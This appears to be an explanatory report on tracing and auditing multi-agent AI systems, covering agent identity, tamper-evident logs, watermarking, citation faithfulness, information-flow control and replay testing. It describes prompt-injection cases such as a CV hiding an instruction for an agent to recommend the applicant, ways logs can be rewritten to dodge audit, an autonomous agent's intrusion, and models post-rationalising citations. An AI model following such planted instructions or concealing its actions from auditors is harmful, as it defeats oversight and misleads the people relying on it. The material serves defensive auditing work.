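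Even the connection between two companies can hide which agent made a request, because proxies and gateways often end one secure connection and open another. The receiving system then receives the gateway's identity instead of the agent's. An agent can avoid this by signing each message separately, since the signature passes through the gateway intact, but the recipient then has to guard against someone copying an old signed message and sending it again. Whatever the method, the company's own record goes back only as far as the vendor's reply. The company can keep a signed copy of that reply, but it depends on the vendor for any record of how the reply was produced.

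### Standards for agent identity in 2026

The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Its six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. They describe how to combine existing protocols, such as the OAuth 2.0 family for granting limited access, with a newer IETF scheme for identifying running software, and define no new protocols. The July 2026 version expires on 7 January 2027, and the IETF warns readers in its standard notice to cite drafts only as "work in progress".

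In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper, published in February, for a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). Identiverse's conference listing, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports over 600 formal responses and mentions a planned demonstration project. The centre's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". It uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of the February paper's "AI". The centre has released a summary of the responses but has yet to release the draft project description.

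Neither effort has produced a finished standard for agents. A company can already identify software with general methods, but it has to decide for itself how to name short-lived agents, such as a helper agent that exists for forty seconds.

### Human or agent? The case of Moltbook

An identifier shows which account sent a message, but not whether a person or an agent wrote it. That became hard to tell on Moltbook, a discussion forum that opened in late January 2026 for AI agents only. Agents there appeared to found a religion and declare hostility towards humanity, which news media around the world reported.

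Researchers made different assumptions about who was writing. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats every participant as an agent driven by a language model. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more careful. It does not verify that all accounts were non-human, and it limits its conclusions to text that looks as if an agent wrote it.

The caution was justified because the account name on a post did not show whether a person or an agent was behind it. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes how an agent had to solve a puzzle to post, but people could get past it by hand or with a language model and then post through an agent's account. People also wrote the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. A post could therefore come from a person, from an agent that a person had just prompted, or from an agent working through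 its files on a schedule.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human from agent activity by timing. Most agents ran on software called OpenClaw, which woke them at regular intervals of four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone should post at a steady rhythm, and that a person intervening would disrupt that rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. For an account with gaps of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours, the coefficient is about 0.02, while for one with gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 11.5 and 0.2 hours, it is about 1.6. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

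By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li also looked for the first post on each of six viral themes, and none came from an account with a clearly regular rhythm.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, partly because they cover only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. That leaves out 82% of all authors, so the accounts that Li could classify as human-influenced make up less than a tenth of the total. Li had no posts of known origin to check the classifications against, and the timing categories were not significantly linked to promotional wording or to the account owners' characteristics. Posting times are also an unreliable sign of human influence, since an agent might post irregularly because its server failed, and a person can schedule prompts every four hours.

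Li's main check used a shutdown at the turn of the month, after which every agent needed new credentials. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li takes as proof that human-run accounts came back first. But Li also explains a rise in accounts with regular timing after the restart by saying that scheduled agents resumed before people did. Li gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, but the stated start and end times are almost 68 hours apart.

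The evidence that humans were heavily involved in Moltbook is stronger than the evidence for any exact share. Li reports that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. 10a Labs found bursts of up to about 5,000 posts in one minute, which suggests that scripts were used. Establishing the authorship of each post would have required the agent software to record, at the time, whether a schedule or a person had triggered it. Readers would also have needed a reason to trust that record.

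### A chain of four hashes

The supplier has a similar problem. The company can produce a log of the run, but the company also controls the log. A hash chain makes some kinds of tampering visible. Each entry gets a hash computed from its own content and from the previous entry's hash:

h_i = H(record_i, h_(i−1))

H is the function that computes the hash, and nobody can practically find a second text that gives the same one. The first entry uses a fixed starting value for h_0. Here is the supplier run with invented four-character codes (real ones are much longer):

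| i | record_i | h_i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searcher returned A and B | 7c1e |
| 2 | Analyst used A, B and M, and wrote the advice | b204 |
| 3 | Coordinator approved the advice | 19fa |
| 4 | Writer produced the report | e83d |

Suppose someone in the company wants to hide the false note and deletes "and M" from entry 2. An auditor recomputes the hash of the edited entry and gets, say, 4d90, which does not match the stored b204. If the culprit replaces b204 with 4d90, the mismatch moves to entry 3, the coordinator's entry, because its hash, 19fa, was computed using b204. Replacing the hash of entry 3 moves the mismatch to entry 4.

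But the culprit can also recompute h_2, h_3 and h_4, which makes the file consistent again and gives it a new final hash, perhaps 5a67. Only someone who already knows that the fourth hash was e83d can then detect the change.

That is the job of a witness, a party outside the operator's control that regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash. The witness does not need to see the entries, so it learns nothing about the contract. The results below assume it stored "4, e83d" before the tampering.

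| Change to the log | Does the chain alone reveal it? | Does the witness reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit entry 2 and leave the hashes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit entry 2 and recompute every later hash | No | Yes, the latest hash differs |
| Delete entry 2 and recompute every later hash | No | Yes, there are three entries instead of four |
| Delete entry 4 | No | Yes, there are three entries instead of four |
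| Never record that the analyst read M | No | No |

The last row describes the most serious limit. A witness can show that an entry has disappeared since its last check, but it cannot detect an event that the software never recorded. To find such an omission, an auditor needs a second record of the event, such as the memory store's own log. The interval between checks also leaves a gap. If the witness checks every hour, the operator has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries unnoticed.

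Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a small open-source package that builds such chains for agents. The package's author, Brian Kuan, intends to fund the work by running a witness service, so he has a commercial interest in arguing for one. His argument still holds, because a witness that the company runs itself gives the supplier no assurance. Kuan says the users so far are mostly engineers and security researchers trying the package out.

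### Signatures and attestation

A plain hash chain uses no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can rebuild it. If the logging software signs every entry with a private key, an intruder who lacks the key cannot produce valid replacements. But the company still has the key, so its signature does little to reassure the supplier.

Signatures help more when they come from parties with different interests. The data vendor could sign its reply to the searcher, and an outside law firm that reviews the termination letter could sign a receipt containing the letter's hash. The company would then need the signer's key or cooperation to replace either document unnoticed.

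Attestation is a way to check whether the program holding a key is the one everyone believes it to be. In the hardware-backed version, a protected chip computes a hash of the software as it starts and signs the result with a key that the operator cannot extract. A checker then compares that hash with the hash of the approved version. Kasselman and colleagues list such evidence among the signals a company may examine before issuing an agent's credentials, but they do not require any particular signal. On Moltbook, attestation could have distinguished posts sent by unmodified agent software from posts sent by a person's script, although a person could still have told the agent what to write.

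None of these methods makes the content of a record true. In their survey of agent tracing, Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish how a record came about from how well it is protected against later changes. Even in a signed and witnessed chain, the writer's citation of the lawsuit would still be only the writer's own assertion. Such protection also seems uncommon, since the survey found little reporting of traces with either tamper evidence or attestation.

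### Records that show their own gaps

A log can also mislead an honest auditor if it has unmarked gaps. Agent libOS marks several kinds of gap. For example, it records an "unknown" outcome after a crash, and it can change that entry only if the outside service supplies evidence, such as a receipt, through a procedure set up in advance. It does not treat a missing reply as evidence that nothing happened.

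For each model call, Zhang also keeps a list of the stored items that the software considered. The list shows whether the software included each item and the reason, such as "selected", "token_budget" or "capability_denied". It also shows whether the model received the item word for word, in compacted form or cut short.

Suppose that, in the supplier case, the delivery records that contradict M were already in the store, but the software left them out because the analyst's input had reached its maximum length. An ordinary log of the input would contain M but not the delivery records. Zhang's list would contain both, with "token_budget" beside the records. The company would then know to change how the software selects items as well as correct the note.

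Agent libOS can check whether an operation has all the links that its type requires. Zhang warns that a record that passes this check may still describe an unsafe or badly reasoned action. An administrator with direct access to the database can also alter the record. Agent libOS could be combined with a hash chain and an outside witness to address that weakness.

### Keeping hashes or keeping texts

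Halo-record never stores the raw arguments of an action. It keeps their hashes and a summary from which it removes anything that matches common patterns for passwords or personal data. Agent libOS lets an administrator reduce the records of old model calls in stages, from full text to a summary and later to hashes alone. It does not do this by default, and never does it to an operation whose outcome is still open.

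A hash is enough to check a text but not to recover it. If the company has deleted M but an employee finds a copy in an old email, an auditor can hash the copy and confirm that it is exactly what the analyst read. Without a copy, nobody can rerun the analyst to test whether M influenced the advice.

Keeping the texts in a separate store with its own deletion date also works with a hash chain, provided that each entry contains only the text's hash. The company can then delete a text and still verify the chain. If the entry contained the text itself, deleting the text would make the entry's hash impossible to check.

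Hashing also hides short texts poorly. If an entry contains the hash of either "renew" or "do not renew", anyone can hash both phrases and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the company keeps the number secret and deletes it along with the text.

### When only the final text survives

Sometimes there is no log to protect, for example when someone pastes an agent's report into an email to another company or the operator has deleted the trace. Kuan reports in Help Net Security that investigators could retrieve only some of the logs of the autonomous agent that carried out the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

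Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose putting the agent's identity into the text itself. Their method, Implicit Execution Tracing, watermarks the text by adding a statistical pattern that readers do not notice but software can detect. It uses the way a language model writes. For each new token, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one partly at random, favouring high scores.

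The method changes the scores slightly while the agent writes:

1. Each agent has its own key, which determines a fixed pattern of small increases and decreases.
2. Before each new token, the software shuffles the vocabulary in an order that depends on the key and on the preceding text.
3. It adds the agent's pattern to the shuffled scores, restores the original order and picks a token as usual.

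The agent therefore chooses certain tokens a little more often than it otherwise would, and the shuffling means that the favoured tokens keep changing. An auditor who has the keys can repeat the shuffling for every token in the finished text and look up the value that each agent's pattern gives to it. If x_j(a) is the value for token j under agent a's key, the auditor averages it over a window of w tokens:

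f(t, a) = (x_t(a) + x_(t+1)(a) + … + x_(t+w−1)(a)) / w

A single token provides almost no evidence. Over many tokens, the average for the true author tends to stay above zero, while the averages for the other agents stay close to zero. The auditor slides the window along the text, looks for points where the agent with the strongest signal changes, and assigns each stretch between those points to the agent with the strongest signal there. This works even if all the agents run on the same model, because the pattern comes from the key.

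Nian and colleagues tested their method on groups of four to six agents, all running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It attributed between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent, while two general-purpose language models given only the text stayed below 33%. A fairer comparison is with older watermarking methods, which Nian and colleagues adapted by giving each agent its own key. The new method's token accuracy was 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points higher than that of the best adapted method, so most of the benefit comes from using agent-specific marks. The new method had a larger lead in recovering the order in which agents followed one another in the text.

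The marks also helped identify the agent at fault when Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed runs. A language model identified the right agent in 35% to 54% of cases with the names, depending on the procedure, and in at most 4% without them. With identities recovered from the marks, it was right in 22% to 24%. Marking did not measurably reduce the agents' performance on two sets of arithmetic and school mathematics problems, but each set had only 100 problems, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

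Short contributions are hard to attribute. The method worked best with a window of 64 tokens, or about 50 English words, and accuracy fell with much shorter or much longer windows. If one agent inserted a single sentence into another's paragraph, the method could easily attribute it to the wrong author.

Rewriting weakens the signal. Translating the text into French and back reduced token accuracy by 2.4%, doing the same through Chinese reduced it by 5.3%, and replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text reduced it by 5.6%. The losses would probably be larger in a real audit, because Nian and colleagues gave the detector the true boundaries between agents in the rewriting tests, while an auditor would first have to find them in the altered text. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge a mark.

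The method also needs cooperation before anything goes wrong. Every agent must apply its mark honestly, and a trusted auditor must hold a register of the keys. The software must be able to change the model's scores as it generates text, and a company that rents a model from a provider often cannot do this.

For the supplier report, even a perfect detector would identify only the writer, who worded the whole report and whose mark every token would carry. It would not reveal the analyst, whose advice the report passes on, or the note that the analyst had read.

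## Tracing a claim back to its sources

Once the company knows which agent worded the supplier report, it still has to find out where the contents came from. An auditor can do this by splitting the report into claims, following each claim back through messages, summaries, tool results and memory notes to an original source, and judging whether that source supports it.

### Splitting a report into claims

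Suppose the report contains the sentence "The company should not renew the contract, because the supplier faces a lawsuit." That sentence makes three claims:

1. The supplier faces a lawsuit.
2. The company should not renew the contract.
3. The lawsuit is the reason for the advice.

The news story (B) supports claim 1 and gives some grounds for claim 2. Claim 3 is about the run itself, so no newspaper could confirm it. The hypothetical reruns contradict it, because the analyst gave the same advice without B. An auditor who checked the sentence as a whole might find the lawsuit in B and accept all three claims.

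Each claim also has to make sense on its own before a checker can compare it with its source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer that attaches a citation to the single word "tallest". A checker has to expand this to "the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world".

In another of their examples, a user asks how long a character in the novel *The Choice* spends in a coma. The answer, three months, is the only fact the user asked for, but it has no citation, while the words "novel" and "the choice" have five between them. If all five are correct, citation precision (the share of citations that are correct) is 100%, and citation recall (the share of statements that have a correct citation) is two out of three.

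*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that automatically breaks a language model's medical answer into single facts and links each one to its source documents. Answers from smaller models improved the most. The paper also cites a randomised study in which clinicians trusted recommendations presented this way much more than those with conventional explanations. Greater trust is a benefit only if the links are right, and a model that splits text can easily drop a word such as "alleged".

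### Following a claim to its source

For claim 1, the auditor works backwards through the recorded links:

1. The writer used only the analyst's advice, which mentions the lawsuit.
2. The analyst used the accounts (A), B and the memory note (M). Only B mentions a lawsuit.
3. The searcher took B from a newspaper's website.
4. The newspaper based its story on a court filing, which is the original source.

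The log covers the first three steps. For the last one, the auditor has to look outside the run.

The auditor then judges the source. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. B exists and supports claim 1, but a company about to end a contract would probably want to see the court filing as well. According to the article, ordinary citation displays often show only whether the source exists, and sometimes not even that.

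SourceCheckup, a 2025 evaluation by Wu and colleagues, tested whether the sources that language models cited supported the medical statements in their answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that a working link did not guarantee that the source fully supported the statement, even when the model retrieved documents before answering.

Drafts of a medical guideline had problems of all three kinds. For *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, reviewers checked updates on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a type of cancer, that a GPT model and a Gemini model had drafted. They counted 62 errors from GPT and 36 from Gemini. GPT invented 12 studies and extracted the wrong study data 15 times. Gemini often presented early-phase results as standard care. Gemini reported 20 of 23 study end points correctly, and GPT reported 16 of 26. The drafts covered only one disease, so these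 counts don't give a general error rate, but they show that plausible text can contain many errors of this kind.

### Where the path gets lost

Agents reword almost everything they pass on. If story B reports that "a former customer has filed a suit", the analyst might write "legal exposure" and the writer "serious legal problems". A search of the log for "legal problems" would not find B. The meaning has also shifted a little at each step. Each message may be a fair paraphrase of the one before, but the final wording goes beyond the story, so the auditor should compare the report with B itself.

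Claims are harder to trace when a summary merges sources. Suppose the analyst condenses documents A and B into "weak finances and a lawsuit make this supplier a risk". The recorded links connect that sentence to both documents but don't show which document supports which part. An agent can attach a source to every phrase as it writes, but these are declared links, which someone still has to check.

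A note in an agent's memory may have been accurate when the agent wrote it, but the web page it came from may have changed since. Without a saved copy of the page, an auditor with the correct address may still not find the text the agent read.

Repetition can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a newspaper is four times as likely to report a lawsuit when there is one as when there isn't. Starting from even odds, one report raises the odds to 4 to 1, and three independent reports raise them to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. But if the searcher, the analyst and the coordinator all mention the lawsuit because they rely on B, the odds stay at 4 to 1. The auditor should therefore count original sources rather than agents, and should count two newspapers that copied the same news agency story as one source.

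### Correct citations and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the source supports the statement. Wallat and colleagues call it faithful only if the source also causally affected the statement. By that standard, the citation of B is faithful for claim 1, assuming the agents learned of the lawsuit from B. It is not faithful for claim 2, because the analyst would have advised against renewal even without B.

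How a system produces citations affects how likely they are to be faithful. Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents that agree with it. These citations may be correct, but they cannot identify what the model used, because the model had not read those documents when it wrote the answer. Other systems retrieve documents first and ask the model to cite them as it answers. Those citations can be faithful, but they are not guaranteed to be.

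Wallat and colleagues tested a system of the second type, built on Cohere's Command R+, a model trained to answer from retrieved documents. They used a set of 1,444 real user questions that Wikipedia can answer, and gave the model five passages for each one. The experiment went as follows:

1. The model answered each question with citations.
2. The researchers took a short cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".
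3. They added that phrase, without any context, to a different document.
4. The model answered again with the altered document among its sources.

The bare phrase is not evidence for anything, so the model should not have cited the altered document for it. The model did so in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else.

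Wallat and colleagues interpret this as post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from what it learned in training and then looks for a matching document. The result is good evidence that Command R+ often chose citations by matching words, but weaker evidence about where the answers came from, because the model may have used a proper source and then added a superfluous citation. The paper's abstract reports that "up to 57%" of citations are unfaithful, but that is the rate for planted documents, not for citations in ordinary use. The test also covers only one model and assumes that adding an irrelevant document does not change how the model reaches its answer.

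A correct citation is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether there is a lawsuit, but the purchasing officer needs a faithful one to know whether the advice will change once the parties settle.

### Labels that every output inherits

Software can attach a label to every source and carry the labels forwards, instead of following one claim backwards. Security engineers call this information-flow control. They use it to keep secrets from leaking and to stop untrusted text from triggering important actions.

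*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a system that applies information-flow control to AI agents. A model's output inherits the combined labels of all the text the model received. How labels combine depends on their purpose. Labels that list who may read a text combine by keeping only the names on both lists. If the officer and the finance director may read A, and the officer and the IT department may read M, only the officer may read a text based on both. When labels list who could have written the content, the combined label includes every name from both lists.

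To trace sources, the software can use the names of the sources as labels:

labels(advice) = {A} ∪ {B} ∪ {M} = {A, B, M}

The coordinator's approval and the report both inherit all three labels from the advice. The officer can now see that M may have reached the report, which the citation alone did not show. But the labels would be the same if the analyst had ignored M and relied entirely on B, so they show that each source could have contributed but not which one mattered.

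Costa and colleagues accept this because nobody can yet trace labels precisely through a language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still describes such tracing as an open problem. During a long run, nearly every output ends up with nearly every label, which Štorek, Holzer and colleagues call "taint explosion" in *GIF* (2026).

Labels are more informative when they are absent. If the delivery records (L) have a label and the report doesn't, then no text from L reached the report by a route that the software tracks. L might still have had an indirect effect. Suppose the coordinator reads L and decides on that basis not to ask for a second analysis. The missing analysis leaves no text that could carry a label, and Fides does not track this sort of influence. *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that keep information between tasks, goes part of the way. It checks a plan step by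 step and combines the labels of a step's inputs with a label for the conditions under which the step runs:

labels(step) = labels(conditions) ⊔ labels(input 1) ⊔ … ⊔ labels(input n)

The symbol ⊔ means "combined with". If the plan runs a step only when L shows late deliveries, that step's output inherits L's label even if it contains nothing from L.

Broad labels work well for security. With suitable policies, Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that agents read. Knowing that untrusted text might have influenced a risky action is enough to block it, but explaining the supplier decision requires more than knowing what might have influenced it.

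### Attempts to narrow the labels

Fides narrows labels by keeping text away from the model that plans the work. If a document would add a restriction to the planner's context, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading the document. If the planner needs information from the document, a separate model without tools reads it and replies in a fixed format, such as yes or no. Under the same security policies, Fides completed 8% more AgentDojo tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

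A company's policy may treat a yes-or-no reply as safe because it carries at most one bit of information, but one bit could be enough to harm the supplier. If the planner asks whether the supplier delivers on time, and the separate model reads M and answers "no", that answer could turn the advice against renewal.

Costa and colleagues also describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues, which identifies the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone. The new response needs only the labels of those messages. If the analyst gives the same advice from M alone, the label shrinks from {A, B, M} to {M}. This shows that M was enough to produce the advice, but not whether the accounts would have been enough too.

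Štorek and colleagues measure influence inside the model. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Their method, GIF, estimates how far the model's output probabilities shift when the embeddings of one passage change slightly. For these small changes, it approximates the model as a noisy channel, with the change as the input, and calculates how much information about the change would show up in the output:

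I = ½ log₂ det(I_s + τJJᵀ) = ½ Σ log₂(1 + τσᵢ²)

Here I is the information in bits, I_s is an identity matrix, τ is the size of the changes, and J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to them. Each σᵢ is the strength of the response in one direction. With τ = 1, a direction with strength 3 contributes about 1.7 bits and a direction with strength 0.1 contributes less than 0.01. In an example from the paper, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the agent to recommend them. GIF assigns 82 bits to that instruction, 27 to the employer's own criteria and 16 to the rest of the text.

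Štorek and colleagues report that GIF caught nearly all harmful flows on three benchmarks. They also provide a machine-checked proof that, under certain assumptions, GIF does not underestimate the flow from small changes. The proof doesn't cover large changes, such as deleting M or replacing it with the opposite statement. GIF also needs access to a model's internal calculations. For closed models, Štorek and colleagues used a small open model instead and found that the results carried over well, but the measurement then comes from a model that did not write the advice.

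NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) present in *Ghost in the Agent*, works from the log after a run. It looks for traces of untrusted sources in risky tool calls, such as sending an email, and moves from cheap checks to expensive ones:

1. It searches for a unique code that it had added to the source.
2. It measures how much wording the source and the tool call share.
3. It compares their meanings using embeddings.
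4. It splits long sources into chunks and compares each one.
5. If none of these finds a match, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call without the source.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, half of which they had designed so that untrusted content reached or influenced a risky call. NeuroTaint flagged 187 of those 200 and 16 of the others. Fides, used as a comparison, flagged 108 of the first group and 106 of the second, which is close to guessing. This confirms that we can learn little about what travelled along a path from knowing only that the path was possible. The comparison is a little unfair, however, because Fides is meant to block possible flows, not to identify real ones.

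Most of NeuroTaint's misses involved content that agents had paraphrased repeatedly or retrieved from memory later. Most of its false alarms involved outputs on the same topic as the source, or outputs the model could have written from general knowledge. The scores are based on the flows each scenario was designed to produce, not the flows that occurred in each run. When Cai and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, the share of designed flows that NeuroTaint found fell from 94% to 55%, partly because the stronger model resisted some of the attacks, which left fewer flows to find.

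NeuroTaint would have difficulty with the supplier report. If the company listed both B and M as untrusted, the text comparison would link the report to B, because both mention a lawsuit. The final check runs only when the text comparisons find nothing, so the audit could stop at B without testing M. Even if the check ran, it would rely on a language model's prediction of what the agent would have done, which is weaker evidence than rerunning the agent.

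### The history of a memory note

Labels usually disappear when a run ends, unless the software stores them with the agent's notes. NeuroTaint saves the labels as part of each note and restores them when an agent retrieves the note. In one of Cai and colleagues' scenarios, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast on day 1, and a report written in another session on day 4 includes it. The restored label connects the report to the original document.

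To trace M in both directions, the memory store needs to record not only its author and source but also when another note replaced it and which steps read it in the meantime. With invented dates, its history could look like this:

| Date | Event | Link to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | An agent misreads an email (E) and writes M | M came from E |
| 9 April | Another agent reads M and writes a note (N) that ranks the supplier as the least reliable | N came from M |
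| 4 June | The analyst reads M and advises against renewal | The analysis used M |
| 11 June | The officer finds the delivery records (L) and corrects the note | The new note replaces M and came from L |

The correction on 11 June does not change N. In July, an agent might retrieve the corrected note together with N and conclude that the supplier delivers on time but is still unreliable. If nobody had corrected M, the same agent could have retrieved M and N and treated them as two confirmations, although both come from one misread email. The company can follow the links from M to find N and withdraw it too.

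The record should also include the reason for the replacement. If the supplier was late in March but had improved by June, the agents' April advice could still have been reasonable. If M was wrong from the start, the company needs to review every output that used it. The history lists those outputs but doesn't show which of them relied on M. The links also break if a person copies a note into another system by hand.

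### Where the trail ends

Some claims have no source in the run. Suppose the analyst had added that lawsuits like this one often bankrupt small suppliers, but none of A, B or M mentioned bankruptcy. The model may have learned this in training or made it up, and the log would look the same either way. Several agents that run on the same model may repeat the claim, which makes it look corroborated even though no document supports it.

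Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, explains that these parameters do not link back to the training data by default. The amount of data makes the search harder, since a single public dataset, FineWeb, contains up to 15 trillion tokens. Major developers also keep their leading models' training data secret, so a company that rents such a model usually cannot search that data for a statement about bankruptcy.

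With access to the data, researchers can estimate which training examples affected a prediction. The direct method is to remove one example, train the model again and compare the results, but repeating this for every example would cost far too much. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Training normally finds the parameters θ that minimise the average loss L, a measure of error, over n examples. An influence function gives one example z a small extra weight ε and calculates how the best parameters would shift:

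θ(ε, z) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + εL(z, θ)

Setting ε to −1/n cancels the example's own term in the sum, which is the same as removing it.

In *From XAI to XEE*, Missier, Torlone and colleagues (2025) combine an estimate of this kind with provenance records for the training data. They trained a small neural network to predict who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. For one passenger, their software listed the three most influential training records. It then traced one of those, passenger 234, and found that data preparation had replaced her missing age with the median. Neither method alone would have revealed that the prediction drew on a record with a filled-in age.

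Missier and colleagues did not check why those three records ranked highest, and they note that different influence methods may give different results. Their example uses a small table, and they leave text and larger models to future work. Even a reliable ranking would show only which examples influenced the model, not whether those examples were true. The auditor can record that the run contains no source for the bankruptcy claim, then look for outside evidence, such as insolvency statistics. Those figures could show whether the claim is right, but not where the analyst got it.

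## Testing which inputs made a difference

Tracing sources gives the purchasing officer three inputs that could have shaped the supplier advice: the accounts (A), the news story (B) and the memory note (M). The analyst received all three, but they may not all have influenced the advice. To test whether one did, an engineer can change it and run the analyst again.

In *ReplayLens*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained five pairs of small models to pick the option with the highest total score in a history of past results. The two models in each pair made the same choices on the original histories. The researchers then reordered the entries without altering them. One model in each pair never changed its choice, while the other changed it in 54% to 80% of cases, depending on the pair. An auditor with only the original histories and choices could not have known that one model in each pair depended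 on the order of the entries.

### How a replay works

A replay runs part of a system again, with its inputs unchanged or with one of them altered. To test M, an engineer would:

1. Freeze everything else, including the model version, the instructions and the sampling settings. If the step used tools, supply the saved results instead of calling the tools again.
2. Run the analyst several times on the original input.
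3. Take M out of the input.
4. Run the analyst the same number of times on the altered input.
5. Compare how often it advises against renewal in each set of runs.

Step 2 matters even though the log already contains one run on the original input, because that run may have been a fluke. If the analyst advises against renewal in only three of ten unaltered runs, the recorded advice depended heavily on chance, and no input fully explains it.

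Tests can do more than remove an input. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes open-source software that can also force the agent to take a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit earlier messages or switch to another model from a given step onwards. It can also rerun the same model with nothing changed, which shows how much the outcome depends on chance at that step.

### Deleting, masking or replacing

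Deleting M shows what the analyst would have advised if it had never read the note, but a deletion can also change the meaning of the surrounding text. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John.

Masking replaces M with a placeholder such as "note removed". This keeps the layout, but the analyst may become more cautious because it can see that something is missing.

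The engineer can also replace M, either with an irrelevant note of similar length or with its opposite, "the supplier delivers on time". Using the opposite note can reveal an influence that deletion misses. Suppose the analyst advises against renewal whenever it has no evidence of punctual delivery. Deleting M would then make no difference, but replacing M with its opposite would reverse the advice.

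All of these changes can produce an input unlike those the model normally receives. If the software always supplies at least one memory note, an empty memory section is unusual, and that might be what changes the analyst's output. The engineer can try two or three kinds of change and be more confident in the result if it is the same each time.

Xu and colleagues reduced this problem by rearranging information instead of removing it. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a history of 24 past results and asked it to choose among four strategies for sampling data. When they swapped the scores between strategies, 81% of its choices changed, after a correction for chance. When they moved each strategy and its score together to a new position, none changed. Astra was therefore using the link between strategy and score, not the position of the entry. Xu and colleagues had designed the histories so that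 simple rules for choosing would disagree, so the 81% figure cannot be generalized to ordinary logs.

### Rerunning one step or everything after it

Rerunning only the analyst shows whether M influenced the advice. The engineer also has to rerun the approval and writing steps to learn whether M influenced the report. M can change the advice without changing the report. For example, if the coordinator rejects any advice to renew with a supplier that faces a lawsuit, the report will read "do not renew" with or without M.

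Longer reruns can also reveal indirect effects. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes an agent that had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. It first found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent then used her name in its next search, which found the answer.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested how much each document influenced a search agent, using 1,000 questions and the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They deleted the documents the agent had read, one at a time, and reran everything from that point. The median document made no difference to the answer, the quality of the next search or the number of searches. They also measured how much each document helped a separate model that was given only that document and the question. That score had almost no correlation with the effect of deleting the document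 (−0.026), so a document's apparent relevance was a poor guide to its influence. The low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 3.3% of the documents helped the separate model at all. The researchers also relied on settings that reduce chance variation instead of averaging over repeated runs, so some of the measured effects may be noise.

A longer rerun has more steps at which chance can change the outcome. Shah points out that regenerating an early step also regenerates every later one, so a harmless early step can appear to matter, which complicates any automated search for the faulty step. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, a method for teams of agents that holds the conversation fixed up to one agent's message, tries alternative messages and follows their effects.

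A replay must not repeat some actions, such as sending a termination letter, so the engineer has to disconnect the real tool and return a saved or simulated reply. Saved replies work only while the agent makes the same requests as before. If the searcher looks for something new after a change, the log contains no reply for that search, and a live search may find pages that did not exist during the original run. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope and uses simulated ones.

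### Variation between identical runs

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model always pick the highest-scoring token, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that outputs from hosted services still vary. Willison (2025) reports that the main reason is that the service processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. The batch size affects the order of the arithmetic, which causes tiny rounding differences that can change which of two closely scored tokens the model picks. According to Suiche, in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model and got 80 different outputs, which matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

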